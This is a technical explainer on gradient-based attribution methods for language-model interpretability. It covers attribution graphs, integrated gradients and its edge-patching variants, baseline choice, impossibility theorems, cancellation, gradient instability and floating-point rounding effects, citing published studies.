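In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) take the frozen approach to its limit by building a copy of the network in which the direct effect of one unit on another is linear. They then calculate those effects exactly, rather than approximating the effects in the original network.

The first step is to train a cross-layer transcoder, an auxiliary network that imitates the MLP blocks using a large set of learned features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. When these features replaced the MLP blocks in an 18-layer test model, its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. The test excluded prompts that the original model got wrong or that were easy for it.

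That isn't accurate enough to explain individual outputs, so for each prompt they build a more closely matched copy in three steps:

1. Record the attention weights and normalisation divisors on that prompt and hold them fixed.
2. Replace the MLP blocks with the transcoder's features.
3. Add whatever the features fail to reproduce as a fixed error term at each layer and position.

The copy's activations and output now match the original's exactly on this prompt. The total input to each feature is a simple sum over earlier features, the prompt's tokens and the error terms. The contribution of an earlier feature s to a later feature t is

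edge = (activation of s) × (weight from s to t)

This is gradient times activation, with the gradient blocked at every nonlinear step. The edges into a feature always sum to its total input, so a feature with a total input of 5 might have edges of 3, 2.5 and −0.5. The resulting network of features and edges is called an attribution graph. Ameisen and colleagues remove the weakest parts to make the graph readable, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained.

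These edges have no curvature error because the total input to a feature is linear in the activations of earlier features, but they are exact only for the copy. The copy matches the original on the unaltered prompt but is not guaranteed to respond to a change in the same way. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point and diverges further away. The error therefore comes from differences between the copy and the original, rather than from predicting an effect within one network, as in attribution patching.

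### Testing the copy against the original

Ameisen and colleagues tested this difference in several ways. They used the graph to calculate each feature's total influence on the output, including through indirect routes, and then removed features from the original model. The influence scores predicted the effects of removal better than the features' activations or their direct edges to the output did. For pairs of features, the graph's influence score had a Spearman correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect on the later feature of removing the earlier one. The graph can therefore suggest hypotheses, but the correlation is too low to justify relying on any single edge.

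They then made the same change in both networks and compared the responses one layer later. The cosine similarity was about 0.8, where 1 would mean the same direction, and the normalised squared error was about 0.4. If the error is normalised by the squared size of the true response, most of it comes from the difference in direction, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 gives an error of 1 − 0.8² = 0.36 even with the best possible scaling.

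The differences grew with each further layer. The direction of the response became less accurate, and its size could become very inaccurate, especially with larger sets of features. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the frozen normalisation divisors are the cause. In the original model, a change that makes the residual stream longer also increases the divisor, which limits the effect on later layers. The copy lacks this limit because its divisors are fixed.

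Freezing the attention weights causes a different problem, because the graph then shows what information moved between tokens but not why the model moved it. In one example, the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows clear paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but gives "National" almost no influence. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that this word mainly affects where the model attends, which the graph can't represent.

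Their experiments on individual prompts can't fill this gap, because they also hold attention weights fixed in the original model. They can still test other parts of a graph. For the sum 36 + 59, the graph shows separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the answer. Suppressing features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98 but left the path for approximate size mostly intact, as the graph predicted.

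### Applying the rules to neurons

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and its features may not work the same way as the original MLP blocks. In 2026, several researchers applied the altered backward rules to a model's neurons instead. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons can describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse-autoencoder features do. About 100 neurons were enough to control the model's behaviour on a standard subject–verb agreement test. On questions that require finding a city's state and then that state's capital, small groups of neurons encoded the intermediate steps, and changing their activations changed the answer.

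Jafari and colleagues needed about 1,500 neurons to explain half of Pythia-70M's performance on subject–verb agreement. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because they kept only the selected neurons and measured how much of the performance remained. A small set of neurons may be able to change an output without being able to produce it alone.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses relevance patching only as a first filter. It scores the neurons of Pythia-1B on 400 agreement examples, keeps a broad set of candidates and tests them by intervention. All 18 neurons in the final circuit ranked in the top 35 under both relevance patching and integrated gradients, and the two methods shared 44 of their top 50 neurons.

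This study multiplies each neuron's activation by its coefficient, which corresponds to setting the neuron to zero. The altered rules suit this case best. The study's scoring gives too little weight to neurons that work through later MLP blocks, but the alternative can credit both an earlier and a later neuron for the same effect.

The two methods agreed much less in a broader comparison. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) ran both on six tasks and five models, with 1,000 examples per task. For heads and MLP blocks, the Spearman correlation between the two methods' scores on the same example averaged 0.36. Li and Subramani then built a circuit for each task from the components that ranked in the top 10% on at least half of the examples. The two methods' circuits had an overlap of 0.23, measured as the number of shared components divided by the number in either circuit.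 For neurons, the overlap was 0.16. Circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks overlapped far more, at 0.56.

The methods may agree better in Pythia-1B because the comparison is easier. It covers one task in one model, pools the scores over many examples and includes only the top 50 neurons, where a few strong effects are likely to stand out under any reasonable method. Li and Subramani's circuits extend much further down the ranking. Both methods are meant to approximate activation patching, so the low agreement on those circuits means that at least one method is often wrong about which components matter, and only exact patching can show which method that is.

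## What is gained by averaging gradients along a path?

Relevance patching replaces the slope at the base activation with a different multiplier. Integrated gradients keeps the ordinary slope but averages it over many points between the base and source activations. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method to score a network's inputs, such as the pixels of an image. Researchers now use it on internal activations too.

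Suppose an activation moves in a straight line from a to a + δ. The attribution of its i-th entry is

IG_i = δ_i × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂a_i (a + tδ) dt

The integral is the average slope for entry i along the line. The attributions add up to the total change in the metric, a property that Sundararajan and colleagues call completeness. The proof takes two lines. The chain rule gives the rate at which the metric changes along the line, and integrating that rate from t = 0 to t = 1 gives the total change:

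d/dt M(a + tδ) = Σ_i δ_i · ∂M/∂a_i (a + tδ)

M(a + δ) − M(a) = Σ_i δ_i × ∫₀¹ ∂M/∂a_i (a + tδ) dt = Σ_i IG_i

The left-hand side of the second line is the measured effect. A Taylor estimate is accurate only for a small patch, but this equation holds for a patch of any size. The metric only has to be continuous along the path and differentiable almost everywhere on it, so the equation still holds when the path crosses the bend in a ReLU.

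### Getting past a flat endpoint

In the earlier example of saturated attention, moving z from 6 to −2 changed the weight σ(z) by −0.88, but attribution patching predicted only −0.02 from the nearly flat slope at 6. The slope rises to 0.25 at z = 0, and its average over the whole path is 0.11. Multiplying this average by the change in z gives −8 × 0.11 = −0.88, which matches the actual change.

Software has to approximate the average with a finite number of gradients. The usual way is to divide the path into equal intervals and compute one gradient in each. For this sigmoid, where the true change is −0.878, the estimates are:

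| Number of gradients | Gradient at the start of each interval | Gradient at the middle of each interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.020 | −0.840 |
| 2 | −0.430 | −1.071 |
| 5 | −0.779 | −0.887 |
| 10 | −0.833 | −0.881 |
| 20 | −0.857 | −0.879 |

Using a single gradient at the start is ordinary attribution patching. From five gradients onwards, doubling the number roughly halves the error in the first column and cuts it to about a quarter in the second. A single midpoint does well only by luck, since two midpoints do much worse.

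*Unlearning-based Neural Interpretations* (Choi, Duplessis and Belongie, 2025) derives a general error bound for equally spaced gradients. The bound is inversely proportional to the number of gradients and rises with the curvature along the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradients usually brought the error within 5%, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was so nonlinear. They advise checking that the attributions add up to the total change, and using more gradients if they don't.

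### What moves along the path

Researchers use the name "integrated gradients" for calculations that move different parts of the network. The choice determines what the scores mean.

If only one component moves and the rest of the base run is held fixed, completeness implies that the sum of its entries' scores converges to its measured effect as the number of steps grows. But each component needs its own set of forward and backward passes. Five gradients take about as much compute as 15 forward passes, whereas patching the component takes one. The multi-step second-order correction has the same drawback. Moving a component alone is therefore worthwhile only for dividing its effect among its entries.

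It takes less computation to move all the activations in a layer together and compute every gradient at once. The scores then add up to the effect of patching the whole layer, but an individual score can differ from the effect of patching that activation alone. In the earlier example of M = h₁h₂, patching either activation alone from 0 to 1 has no effect, but integrated gradients gives each a score of ½ because each slope rises from 0 to 1 as the other activation moves. In the reverse direction, patching either one alone lowers M by 1, but each score is −½. The plain gradient gives the exact effect of a single patch in both cases, while averaging divides the joint effect fairly between the two activations.

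The option that takes the least compute is to change only the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the prompt's tokens, and rerun the whole network. Hanna and colleagues do this in EAP-IG, their extension of edge attribution patching. To score an edge, they average the gradient at the downstream component's input over several blends of the two prompts' embeddings, then multiply that average by the full change in the upstream component's output.

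Internal activations needn't move in a straight line or at a constant rate as the input moves along the path, so EAP-IG scores don't generally add up to the effect of any patch. For example, if an input x goes from 0 to 1, with an activation h = x² and a metric M = h², then patching h from 0 to 1 raises M by 1. Along the input path, the slope of M with respect to h is 2x², which averages 2/3. Since h changes by 1 in total, the score converges to 2/3 rather than 1 as we average more gradients.

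For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, with five gradients per path, the options compare as follows:

| What moves | What the exact scores add up to | Forward-and-backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| One head's output | That head's measured effect | 720 |
| All head outputs in one layer | The effect of patching them all together | 60 |
| The input embeddings | No fixed total for the heads | 5 |

### Better circuits without better estimates

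Hanna and colleagues compared EAP-IG with plain edge attribution patching on six tasks in GPT-2 small. They scored every edge, then built circuits of 30 to 1,000 edges by starting from the output and repeatedly adding the highest-scoring edge that led into the circuit. To measure faithfulness, they set every edge outside the circuit to its value on the other prompt, so a score of 1 still means the circuit matches the full model's performance, and 0 means it matches the model's performance on the other prompt.

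EAP-IG circuits were at least as faithful as the plain method's on all six tasks, but the size of the gain varied:

- On naming a capital's country, the gain was at least 0.2 at every circuit size.
- On completing a range of years, it was about 0.1 for small circuits.
- On subject–verb agreement, the plain method's circuits had a faithfulness of zero until they reached 1,000 edges. They lacked the edge from the embeddings to the first MLP block, so many heads in them had no input and had to be removed.
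- On indirect objects, both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while circuits built from exact patching passed 0.8.

The advantage over the plain method also held in GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, where Hanna and colleagues used 100 examples per task.

The paper's own checks don't support the obvious explanation, that EAP-IG estimates the effects of patching more accurately. Its errors weren't consistently smaller than the plain method's, and any difference was tiny compared with the errors themselves. Its estimates correlated more strongly with the measured effects, at above 0.8 on every task, but they ranked the full set of edges less accurately. They were generally better only at identifying roughly the top 50 edges. These findings are compatible because a few large effects can dominate a correlation, and the same few edges can decide whether a small circuit works.

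Accurate integration also seems to matter little. Averaging three gradients gave circuits about as faithful as averaging 50. Averaging only the gradients on the two original prompts, with no blends, matched EAP-IG on every task except subject–verb agreement. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from measuring the slope at a second point in case the function is flat at the first. The two-prompt average would still fail where the function is flat at both ends. For a sigmoid whose input moves from 6 to −6, it predicts a change of −0.03 instead of −0.995.

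Unlike plain edge attribution patching, EAP-IG can also use the Kullback–Leibler divergence as its metric, because the gradient of the divergence is nonzero on the blends.

### Sparse feature circuits

Marks and colleagues move activations one layer at a time, computing ten gradients per path, to score sparse-autoencoder features in Pythia-70M. Computation grows with the number of gradients and the number of layers. They accepted this because the model is small.

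They compared the estimates with exact patches on 30 sentences in which a clause separates the subject from its verb. Attribution patching was accurate for most features but underestimated effects in the first MLP block and the early residual stream, where integrated gradients was much more accurate. Nanda also found attribution patching unreliable in these parts of GPT-2 small.

In the resulting circuits, fewer than 100 features and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on subject–verb agreement in new sentences, provided that the first two layers were left intact. When a clause separates the subject from the verb, some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural, others detect the start of the clause, and later ones promote the matching verb form.

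Marks and colleagues also used the scores to repair a classifier that predicts whether a biography describes a professor or a nurse. In its training data, gender perfectly predicted profession. There was no natural second prompt to compare against, so they scored the effect of setting each feature to zero, then removed the high-scoring features that a person judged irrelevant to the profession. The lowest accuracy among the four combinations of gender and profession rose from 24.4% to 76.0%, and then to 89.0% after they retrained the classifier's final step. The method must have found features that the classifier used, but the experiment doesn't show that a single gradient would have missed them.

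### Steering the path away from flat regions

A straight path can include flat stretches, where gradients are of little use. In *EAP-GP*, Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2025) examined one edge on the indirect-object task and found that the gradient was close to zero over the first and last fifths of the path. Their method builds the path one step at a time. Each step has length one and goes in the direction that most quickly brings the model's output towards its output with the source activation. After five steps, the method averages the gradients and multiplies the result by the full patch difference.

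On GPT-2 small, with 97.5% of the edges removed (about 812 remain), the results were:

| Method | Faithfulness, indirect object | Faithfulness, later year | Time, indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 56.9% | 96.3% | 12.6 s |
| EAP-IG | 62.4% | 97.6% | 49.7 s |
| EAP-GP | 80.1% | 99.8% | 232.5 s |

EAP-GP takes almost five times as long as EAP-IG. Running EAP-IG for the same time probably wouldn't make it match EAP-GP on the indirect-object task, since extra gradients barely improved its circuits in Hanna and colleagues' tests.

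It's less clear that EAP-GP gives better estimates of individual effects. Integrated gradients is right to include flat stretches, which should contribute almost nothing because the metric hardly changes there. Skipping them while still multiplying by the full patch difference inflates the score. When the sigmoid's input moves from 6 to −6, averaging the gradients at 2, 1, 0, −1 and −2 gives an estimate of −2.05, about twice the true change. A proper path integral multiplies each gradient by the step taken at that point, but EAP-GP's formula doesn't. Because EAP-GP takes steps of fixed length, its path also may not end at the source activation.

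Using more than five steps sometimes made the circuits worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this happens because the gradient's direction becomes unstable near the source activation. EAP-GP may therefore be a good way to rank edges, but its scores don't have the meaning that completeness gives to integrated gradients scores.

### The choice of path and baseline

Any smooth path between the same endpoints satisfies completeness, so the attributions have the same total, but different paths can divide that total differently. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂), with the inputs moving from (0, 0) to (1, 3). On the straight path x₁ is always smaller, so it gets the whole change of 1. If we instead change the inputs one at a time and average over both orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, each gets ½. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference for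 one answer over the other somewhat subjective. Activation patching gives both inputs 0, since raising either one alone from 0 leaves the minimum at 0.

In work on input attribution, the starting point of the path is called the baseline, and some baseline is unavoidable. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) proves this with a network whose output is always the same nonzero number. No feature affects the output, so every attribution should be zero, but without a baseline to subtract, the attributions would have to add up to that number.

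The choice of baseline can bias the result. If the baseline is a black image, a black pixel matches it and gets no attribution, even if the network relies on that pixel being dark. Choi and colleagues checked whether a network's confidence rises steadily as the black image turns into the real one, as it should if the baseline contains no evidence. The average rank correlation between position on the path and confidence ranged from 0.28 to 0.88 across six image networks. They describe the baseline problem as "largely unsolved".

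Matched prompts avoid much of this difficulty because the source prompt defines the comparison the researcher wants to make. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proves that if a baseline differs from the input only in the relevant places, only those places receive attribution. The estimate's dependence on the source prompt isn't a defect of the gradient method, because the measured effect depends on that prompt too.

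An embedding halfway between "John" and "Mary" represents no word, and the network never had to process one in training. When only one component is moved, the exact total depends only on the two endpoints, so strange behaviour between them can't change it. That behaviour can still make an estimate from a few gradients inaccurate, and it affects how the total is divided among the component's entries. EAP-IG is less protected because its scores depend on the intermediate gradients even with unlimited steps.

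### When attributions are no better than guessing

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a stronger objection. They consider someone who wants to know how a model's output responds when one feature j varies within a distance r of its current value x_j. The person has two candidate behaviours in mind, such as "rises" and "falls", and must choose between them using only the attributions. The theorem has four conditions:

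- **Completeness.** The attributions always add up to the model's output minus its average output over the baseline distribution. This distribution can be a single point, as in integrated gradients.
- **Linearity.** If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution is the one it would get from its own function alone.
- **A baseline outside the range.** The feature can take values in some interval that extends beyond x_j − r and x_j + r on both sides. The baseline has a positive probability of falling inside this interval but outside the range from x_j − r to x_j + r.
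- **A rich class of models.** For each candidate behaviour, the class includes every function that shows this behaviour throughout the range, whatever the other features are, and is piecewise linear with two pieces outside it.

Specificity is the lowest probability, over all models with the first behaviour, that the person correctly keeps the first hypothesis. Sensitivity is the lowest probability, over all models with the second behaviour, that the person correctly rejects it. Under these conditions,

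specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip achieves 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no rule based on the attributions has a better guarantee.

A one-feature example shows why. The feature's current value is 0, its range is −1 to 1, and the baseline is 3. Within the range, one model outputs x and another outputs −x. Beyond the range, each output changes linearly from its value at 1 to −5 at the baseline. Both models output 0 at the current value, so completeness gives the feature an attribution of 0 − (−5) = 5 in both, although one model's output is rising there and the other's is falling.

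Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments, because attributions might be more reliable on real networks than on these constructions. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, then tested whether attributions could show if the output rose with a feature, and if it was sensitive to that feature, within 10% of the feature's range. Integrated gradients with 20 steps was close to guessing in almost all cases, and the results depended on the baseline. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images. They also prove that, for a small enough range, the plain gradient can always detect whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

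### The case for integrated gradients

The theorem concerns behaviour near the current value, whereas activation patching measures the effect of replacing that value with the source activation. At z = 6, moving the sigmoid's input by 0.5 changes its output by less than 0.002, while moving it to −2 changes the output by −0.88. The integrated gradient measures the large change exactly but is a poor guide to the small one. Widening the range to include the source activation would violate the theorem's third condition, which requires the baseline to lie outside the range. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the task precisely and then testing the model directly, which for a single component means patching it.

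This reply fully defends only the version that moves one component alone. When a whole layer moves together, a score can still misstate the effect of a single patch, as the product h₁h₂ shows, although the theorem doesn't cover that question. Researchers can also avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up its axioms. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument for learned masks, which are trained directly to keep the most useful components.

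The other defence is that the axioms rule out arbitrary results. Integrated gradients depends only on the function a network computes, whereas layer-wise relevance propagation scores can change with the order of multiplication. Sundararajan and colleagues also argued that the straight path is the only path that always treats interchangeable inputs equally. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) points out that averages over several paths can also treat them equally. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that other researchers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they prove uniqueness under several stronger sets of axioms.

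Another advantage of the straight path inside a network is that it gives no credit to directions in which the base and source activations are identical. We can describe a layer's activation using any set of perpendicular axes. If one axis points along δ, only the coordinate on that axis changes along the straight path, so integrated gradients assigns it the entire effect. A path that changes one neuron at a time can also assign credit to the other axes.

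## How do cancellation, gradient noise and rounding destabilise an estimate?

A calculation is numerically unstable if a small error in its input or in one of its steps causes a large relative change in the result. Attribution patching can be unstable because large effects of opposite sign nearly cancel, because the gradient changes sharply between almost identical activations, or because rounding errors are as large as the differences we want to measure.

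### Effects that nearly cancel

Suppose a component has a direct effect of +10 on the metric and an indirect effect of −9.5 through a later layer, for a total of 0.5. The direct effect passes only through the final normalisation on its way to the logits, so the gradient usually predicts it well. The indirect effect also passes through attention or an MLP. If the gradient overestimates its size by 5%, the estimate is

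10 − 1.05 × 9.5 = 0.025

This is 20 times too small, although the estimate for each route is good. The 5% error becomes a 95% error because the indirect effect is 19 times as large as the total. An error of 5% in the other direction would give 0.975, almost twice the true effect. That overestimate does less harm because the component would still be shortlisted for patching, whereas an estimate of 0.025 may exclude it.

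Kramár and colleagues designed a method called GradDrop for these false negatives. It blocks the gradient at the point where one layer adds its output to the residual stream, which removes every route through that layer from the estimate. It does this for each of the L layers in turn and averages the absolute values:

score = (1 / (L − 1)) × Σ_ℓ |estimate with layer ℓ dropped|

The divisor is L − 1 because dropping the component's own layer removes its whole effect and contributes nothing to the sum.

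Pythia-12B has 36 layers. For the component above, dropping its own layer gives 0, dropping the later layer gives 10, and dropping any of the other 34 gives 0.025. The score is (10 + 34 × 0.025) / 35 = 0.31, which moves the component well up the ranking. The score shouldn't be read as an effect size, though, because if the gradient had predicted both routes perfectly, the plain estimate would be exactly 0.5, but GradDrop would give 0.77.

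GradDrop is unlikely to create false negatives. If only five later layers matter to a component, dropping any of the other 30 leaves its estimate unchanged, so its score is at least 30/35, or 86%, of the score without GradDrop.

The method takes one backward pass for each of the model's L layers. Dropping a layer doesn't change the gradients above it, so reusing those gradients reduces the total to (L + 1)/2 passes, or 18.5 for Pythia-12B.

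To test whether cancellation was the cause, Kramár and colleagues divided each component's direct effect by its total effect. In the example this ratio is 20. Among neurons with any direct effect on the city prompt in Pythia-12B, the median was 0.77. For the three worst false negatives that GradDrop corrected, the ratios were 5.35, 12.2 and 0. The first two fit the cancellation explanation well. The third neuron had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect routes, which this ratio can't detect.

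GradDrop helps less when a researcher averages over many prompt pairs. Near-perfect cancellation depends on the details of a particular pair, so the same component usually gets a reasonable estimate on other pairs. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop for single prompt pairs but not for larger sets.

### Gradients that change between nearby inputs

A function can change smoothly overall while its slope varies widely. Take M(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x). The second term never changes the output by more than 0.01, so raising x by 1 changes the output by between 0.98 and 1.02. The gradient estimate of that change is the slope, 1 + 10 cos(1000x), which ranges from −9 to 11. Moving the starting point by about 0.003 can take the estimate from one extreme to the other. A second-order correction makes the estimate less reliable, because the correction can be as large as 5,000.

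In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found that deep networks can behave like this before training. They built ReLU networks that take a single number as input and computed the slope at 256 evenly spaced inputs. In a network with one hidden layer, the slope drifted gradually from one input to the next. In a 24-layer network, it looked like white noise, with neighbouring values almost unrelated.

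The gradient is a sum over all paths through active neurons, and a path contributes to the gradients at two inputs only if every neuron on it is active for both. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that half of each layer's neurons are active for any one input and a quarter for both. Half of the neurons active for one input are then active for the other, so the share of common paths halves at each layer. After L layers, the correlation between the two gradients is therefore 1/2^L, or about one in 17 million for 24 layers.

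Residual connections slow this decay because many paths skip layers. The correlation becomes (3/4)^L, or about 0.001 for 24 layers. Adding batch normalisation makes it fall only in proportion to 1/√L. Scaling down each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream slows the decay further. For a 100-layer network, the theory predicts a correlation of 0.1 without scaling and 0.7 when each output is multiplied by 0.1.

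This result doesn't apply directly to language models, because transformers have residual connections and the analysis covers only untrained networks. Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce the problem.

Trained image classifiers still have unstable gradients. A saliency map colours each pixel of an image according to its attribution score. In 2019, Ghorbani and colleagues and Dombrowski and colleagues showed that an attacker could change a saliency map dramatically, without changing the predicted class, by adding noise too faint to see. Choi and colleagues attribute this to high curvature, which lets a tiny change to the input alter the gradient while barely changing the output. The attack shows that a stable output doesn't guarantee a stable gradient, though it is less of a threat to attribution patching, where the researcher chooses both prompts and can't easily alter a token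 by an imperceptible amount.

### Averaging over noise

SmoothGrad, which Smilkov and colleagues introduced for image models in 2017, averages the gradient over n randomly perturbed copies of the input. Applied to an activation a, it gives

smoothed gradient = (1/n) × Σ_k ∇M(a + ε_k)

where each ε_k is random noise, usually drawn from a normal distribution. In the example with the sine wave, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 spans several waves, so the average slope approaches the correct value of 1. It does so slowly. With 50 samples the typical error is still about 1, as large as the slope itself.

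With unlimited samples, SmoothGrad gives the exact gradient of M averaged over the noise. This differs from the effect of a patch, which moves the activation in one direction rather than equally in all directions. SmoothGrad therefore doesn't correct ordinary curvature. For h₂² at h₂ = 2, symmetric noise leaves the average slope at 4, so the estimated effect of moving h₂ to 1 is still −4, while the true effect is −3. SmoothGrad also helps little when attention is saturated. At z = 6, noise with a standard deviation of 1 raises the sigmoid's average slope only from 0.0025 to about 0.004.

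Integrated gradients is a better match for activation patching because it averages the gradient along the path from the original activation to the patched one. SmoothGrad is useful mainly when the gradient varies over distances much shorter than the patch. The noise must be wide enough to average out the fine variation but narrow enough to preserve the larger shape of the function, and nobody knows the right width in advance.

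### Unstable gradients in a language model

Jafari and colleagues say that noisy gradients cause some of attribution patching's errors in large language models. Their experiments don't separate noise from other causes, because the altered backward rules that improved the estimates also change how normalisation and activation functions contribute to them.

Lee (2026), in *More Bits Won't Fix It*, tested the gradient's stability in Gemma-4-12B, which has 48 layers. The prompts combined text with medical images and were 2,400 to 3,600 tokens long. Lee multiplied every number in every layer's output by 1 plus a small random amount, then compared the gradients in the lowest 12 layers with and without this noise. The comparison used cosine similarity, which is 1 if the gradient's direction didn't change and 0 if the two gradients are perpendicular.

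| Typical relative noise | Runs with cosine similarity above 0.9 |
|---|---|
| 0.0001% or less | 25 of 25 |
| 0.001% | 8 of 10 |
| 0.01% | 3 of 10 |
| 0.1% | 1 of 10 |

At a noise level of 0.1%, half of the gradients had a negative cosine similarity with the original.

These are fine-tuning gradients, taken with respect to small trainable matrices, and no published study seems to have repeated the test on attribution-patching scores. But Lee traced the problem to the gradients at the layers' outputs, and attribution patching multiplies the same kind of gradient by δ. The main difference is the metric, which in the fine-tuning test was the log-probability of a whole answer.

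On the image prompts, most of the sensitivity came from the MLP blocks in layers 19 to 21 at the image tokens. Zeroing the blocks' outputs at those tokens raised the loss only from 0.653 to 0.697, while zeroing them at the text tokens raised it to 1.331. This path therefore dominated the gradient despite having little effect on the output, like the sine wave in the example above. In the most extreme case, a single dark patch near the edge of an image accounted for 54% of the squared length of the gradient reaching layer 11.

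Blocking the gradient through those MLP outputs made it stable at 0.01% noise and improved fine-tuning. But the blocked gradient pointed in a very different direction from the full one and no longer estimates a component's total effect, so blocking isn't clearly a fix for attribution.

### How rounding hides small differences

Rounding is one source of the tiny errors that such a gradient amplifies. Language models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format. Like other floating-point formats, it stores a number as a power of two multiplied by a fraction with a fixed number of binary digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore grows with their size. bfloat16 has 7 digits for the fraction, float16 has 10 and float32 has 23:

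| Size of number | Gap in bfloat16 | Gap in float16 | Gap in float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.0078 | 0.00098 | 0.00000012 |
| 64 to 128 | 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0000076 |
| 512 to 1,024 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.000061 |

Suppose one entry of an activation is 100.1 in the base run and 100.2 in the source run. In bfloat16 both round to 100, so δ is 0. If the values are 100.2 and 100.3, they round to 100 and 100.5, so δ is 0.5, five times the true difference. Storing δ in float32 doesn't help if the two activations had already been rounded to bfloat16.

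The same problem affects the measured effect, which is the difference between two nearly equal outputs. *Factorized Context Attention* (2026) reports that the answer logits of Qwen3-4B move in steps of 0.125, so patching can't reliably detect an effect of 0.05 on one of them. The problem is worse in Pythia-70M, a common test model for attribution methods. *Transformers as Generic Deep Neural Networks* (2026) found that its logits are around 1,000, where adjacent bfloat16 numbers can be 8 apart. Running the model in bfloat16 raised its loss from 4.55 to 6.68.

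When an effect is small and the model runs in bfloat16, a gradient estimate can be more accurate than patching. The derivative of a logit difference is +1 for one logit and −1 for the other, whatever their values, so rounding the logits themselves doesn't affect the backward pass. If the two methods give different values, the patching result may be wrong.

The closest test in circuit discovery used patching instead of gradients. In *PAHQ*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran ACDC on GPT-2 and found that it recovered the indirect-object circuit much less accurately with 8-bit numbers than with 32-bit ones. They attribute this to small differences rounding to zero, and to a small number losing its digits when it is added to a much larger one in the residual stream. Keeping only the head under test in float32 restored much of the lost accuracy.

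Normalisation can magnify these errors. Dividing by a spread of 0.01 turns an input error of 0.001 into an output error of 0.1, and makes the gradient 100 times larger. The gradient also changes rapidly near zero. In a one-number version of normalisation, x / √(x² + 0.00001), the slope is 316 at x = 0 but only 8.7 at x = 0.01. Ordinary residual streams are rarely this close to zero, so this is mainly a problem when the base run already has a component or stream set to zero.

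### Differences between identical runs

Rounding also makes the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16. If we add the two small numbers first, the result is 1.0078. If we add 0.0016 to 1 first, the sum rounds to 1, and it rounds to 1 again when we add 0.0027.

Graphics processors split long sums into pieces, and the split depends on the processor and on how many prompts are in the batch. Different splits round differently, so the same prompt can have different activations in two runs of the same model. In *Factorized Context Attention*, changing only the batch size shifted Qwen3-4B's answer scores by a median of 0.25 and a maximum of 1.75. Repeating a run with the same batch gave exactly the same scores. For comparison, many heads have a measured effect of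 less than 0.25 on a logit difference.

Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the change inside the network. The table gives the median distance between a residual-stream activation in two runs with different batch sizes, as a percentage of the activation's length:

| Model | bfloat16 | float16 | float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3% | 0.17% | 0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.0% | 0.13% | 0 |
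| Gemma-3-4B | 0.49% | failed | 0.00005% |

The factor of about eight between the two 16-bit formats matches float16's three extra binary digits of precision. Gemma-3-4B failed in float16 because its activations exceeded the largest number the format can store.

If the base and source activations differ by 5% of their length, noise of 1% of that length is a fifth of δ. The noise may affect the estimate less than this suggests, because Khatri found that it has no consistent direction, so much of it should average out when we multiply by the gradient. Simple classifiers trained on the same activations were stable, with only 0.076% of their decisions changing between configurations. This stability may not carry over to attribution patching, which depends on a small difference between two activations rather than on a whole activation.

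*Reading the Gate, Not the Interference* (2026) measured the activation difference that arises within each block of merged models, and found that most of the difference measured in bfloat16 was rounding error. When the block ran in float32, the difference shrank to 14–23% of its bfloat16 size and pointed in an almost unrelated direction. Comparisons between two conditions were still valid because the rounding error was similar in both and largely cancelled. Rounding error might also cancel in attribution patching if the base and source runs use identical settings, but this needs testing.

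A simple check for this kind of noise is to look at δ at the positions before the first changed token. In a model such as GPT-2, it should be exactly zero at all of them, so any other value is an artefact of the computation. Running the two prompts with the same batch size and length on the same processor should remove most of the noise. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) describes software that keeps the order of addition fixed for all batch sizes but makes matrix multiplication about 20% slower.

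### Repeating the calculation in float32

The most direct test for rounding is to repeat both forward passes and the backward pass in float32. A large change in the estimate means the bfloat16 value was unreliable. If the estimate barely changes but still differs from the effect measured by patching in float32, rounding is probably not the cause, and curvature is the first thing to suspect.

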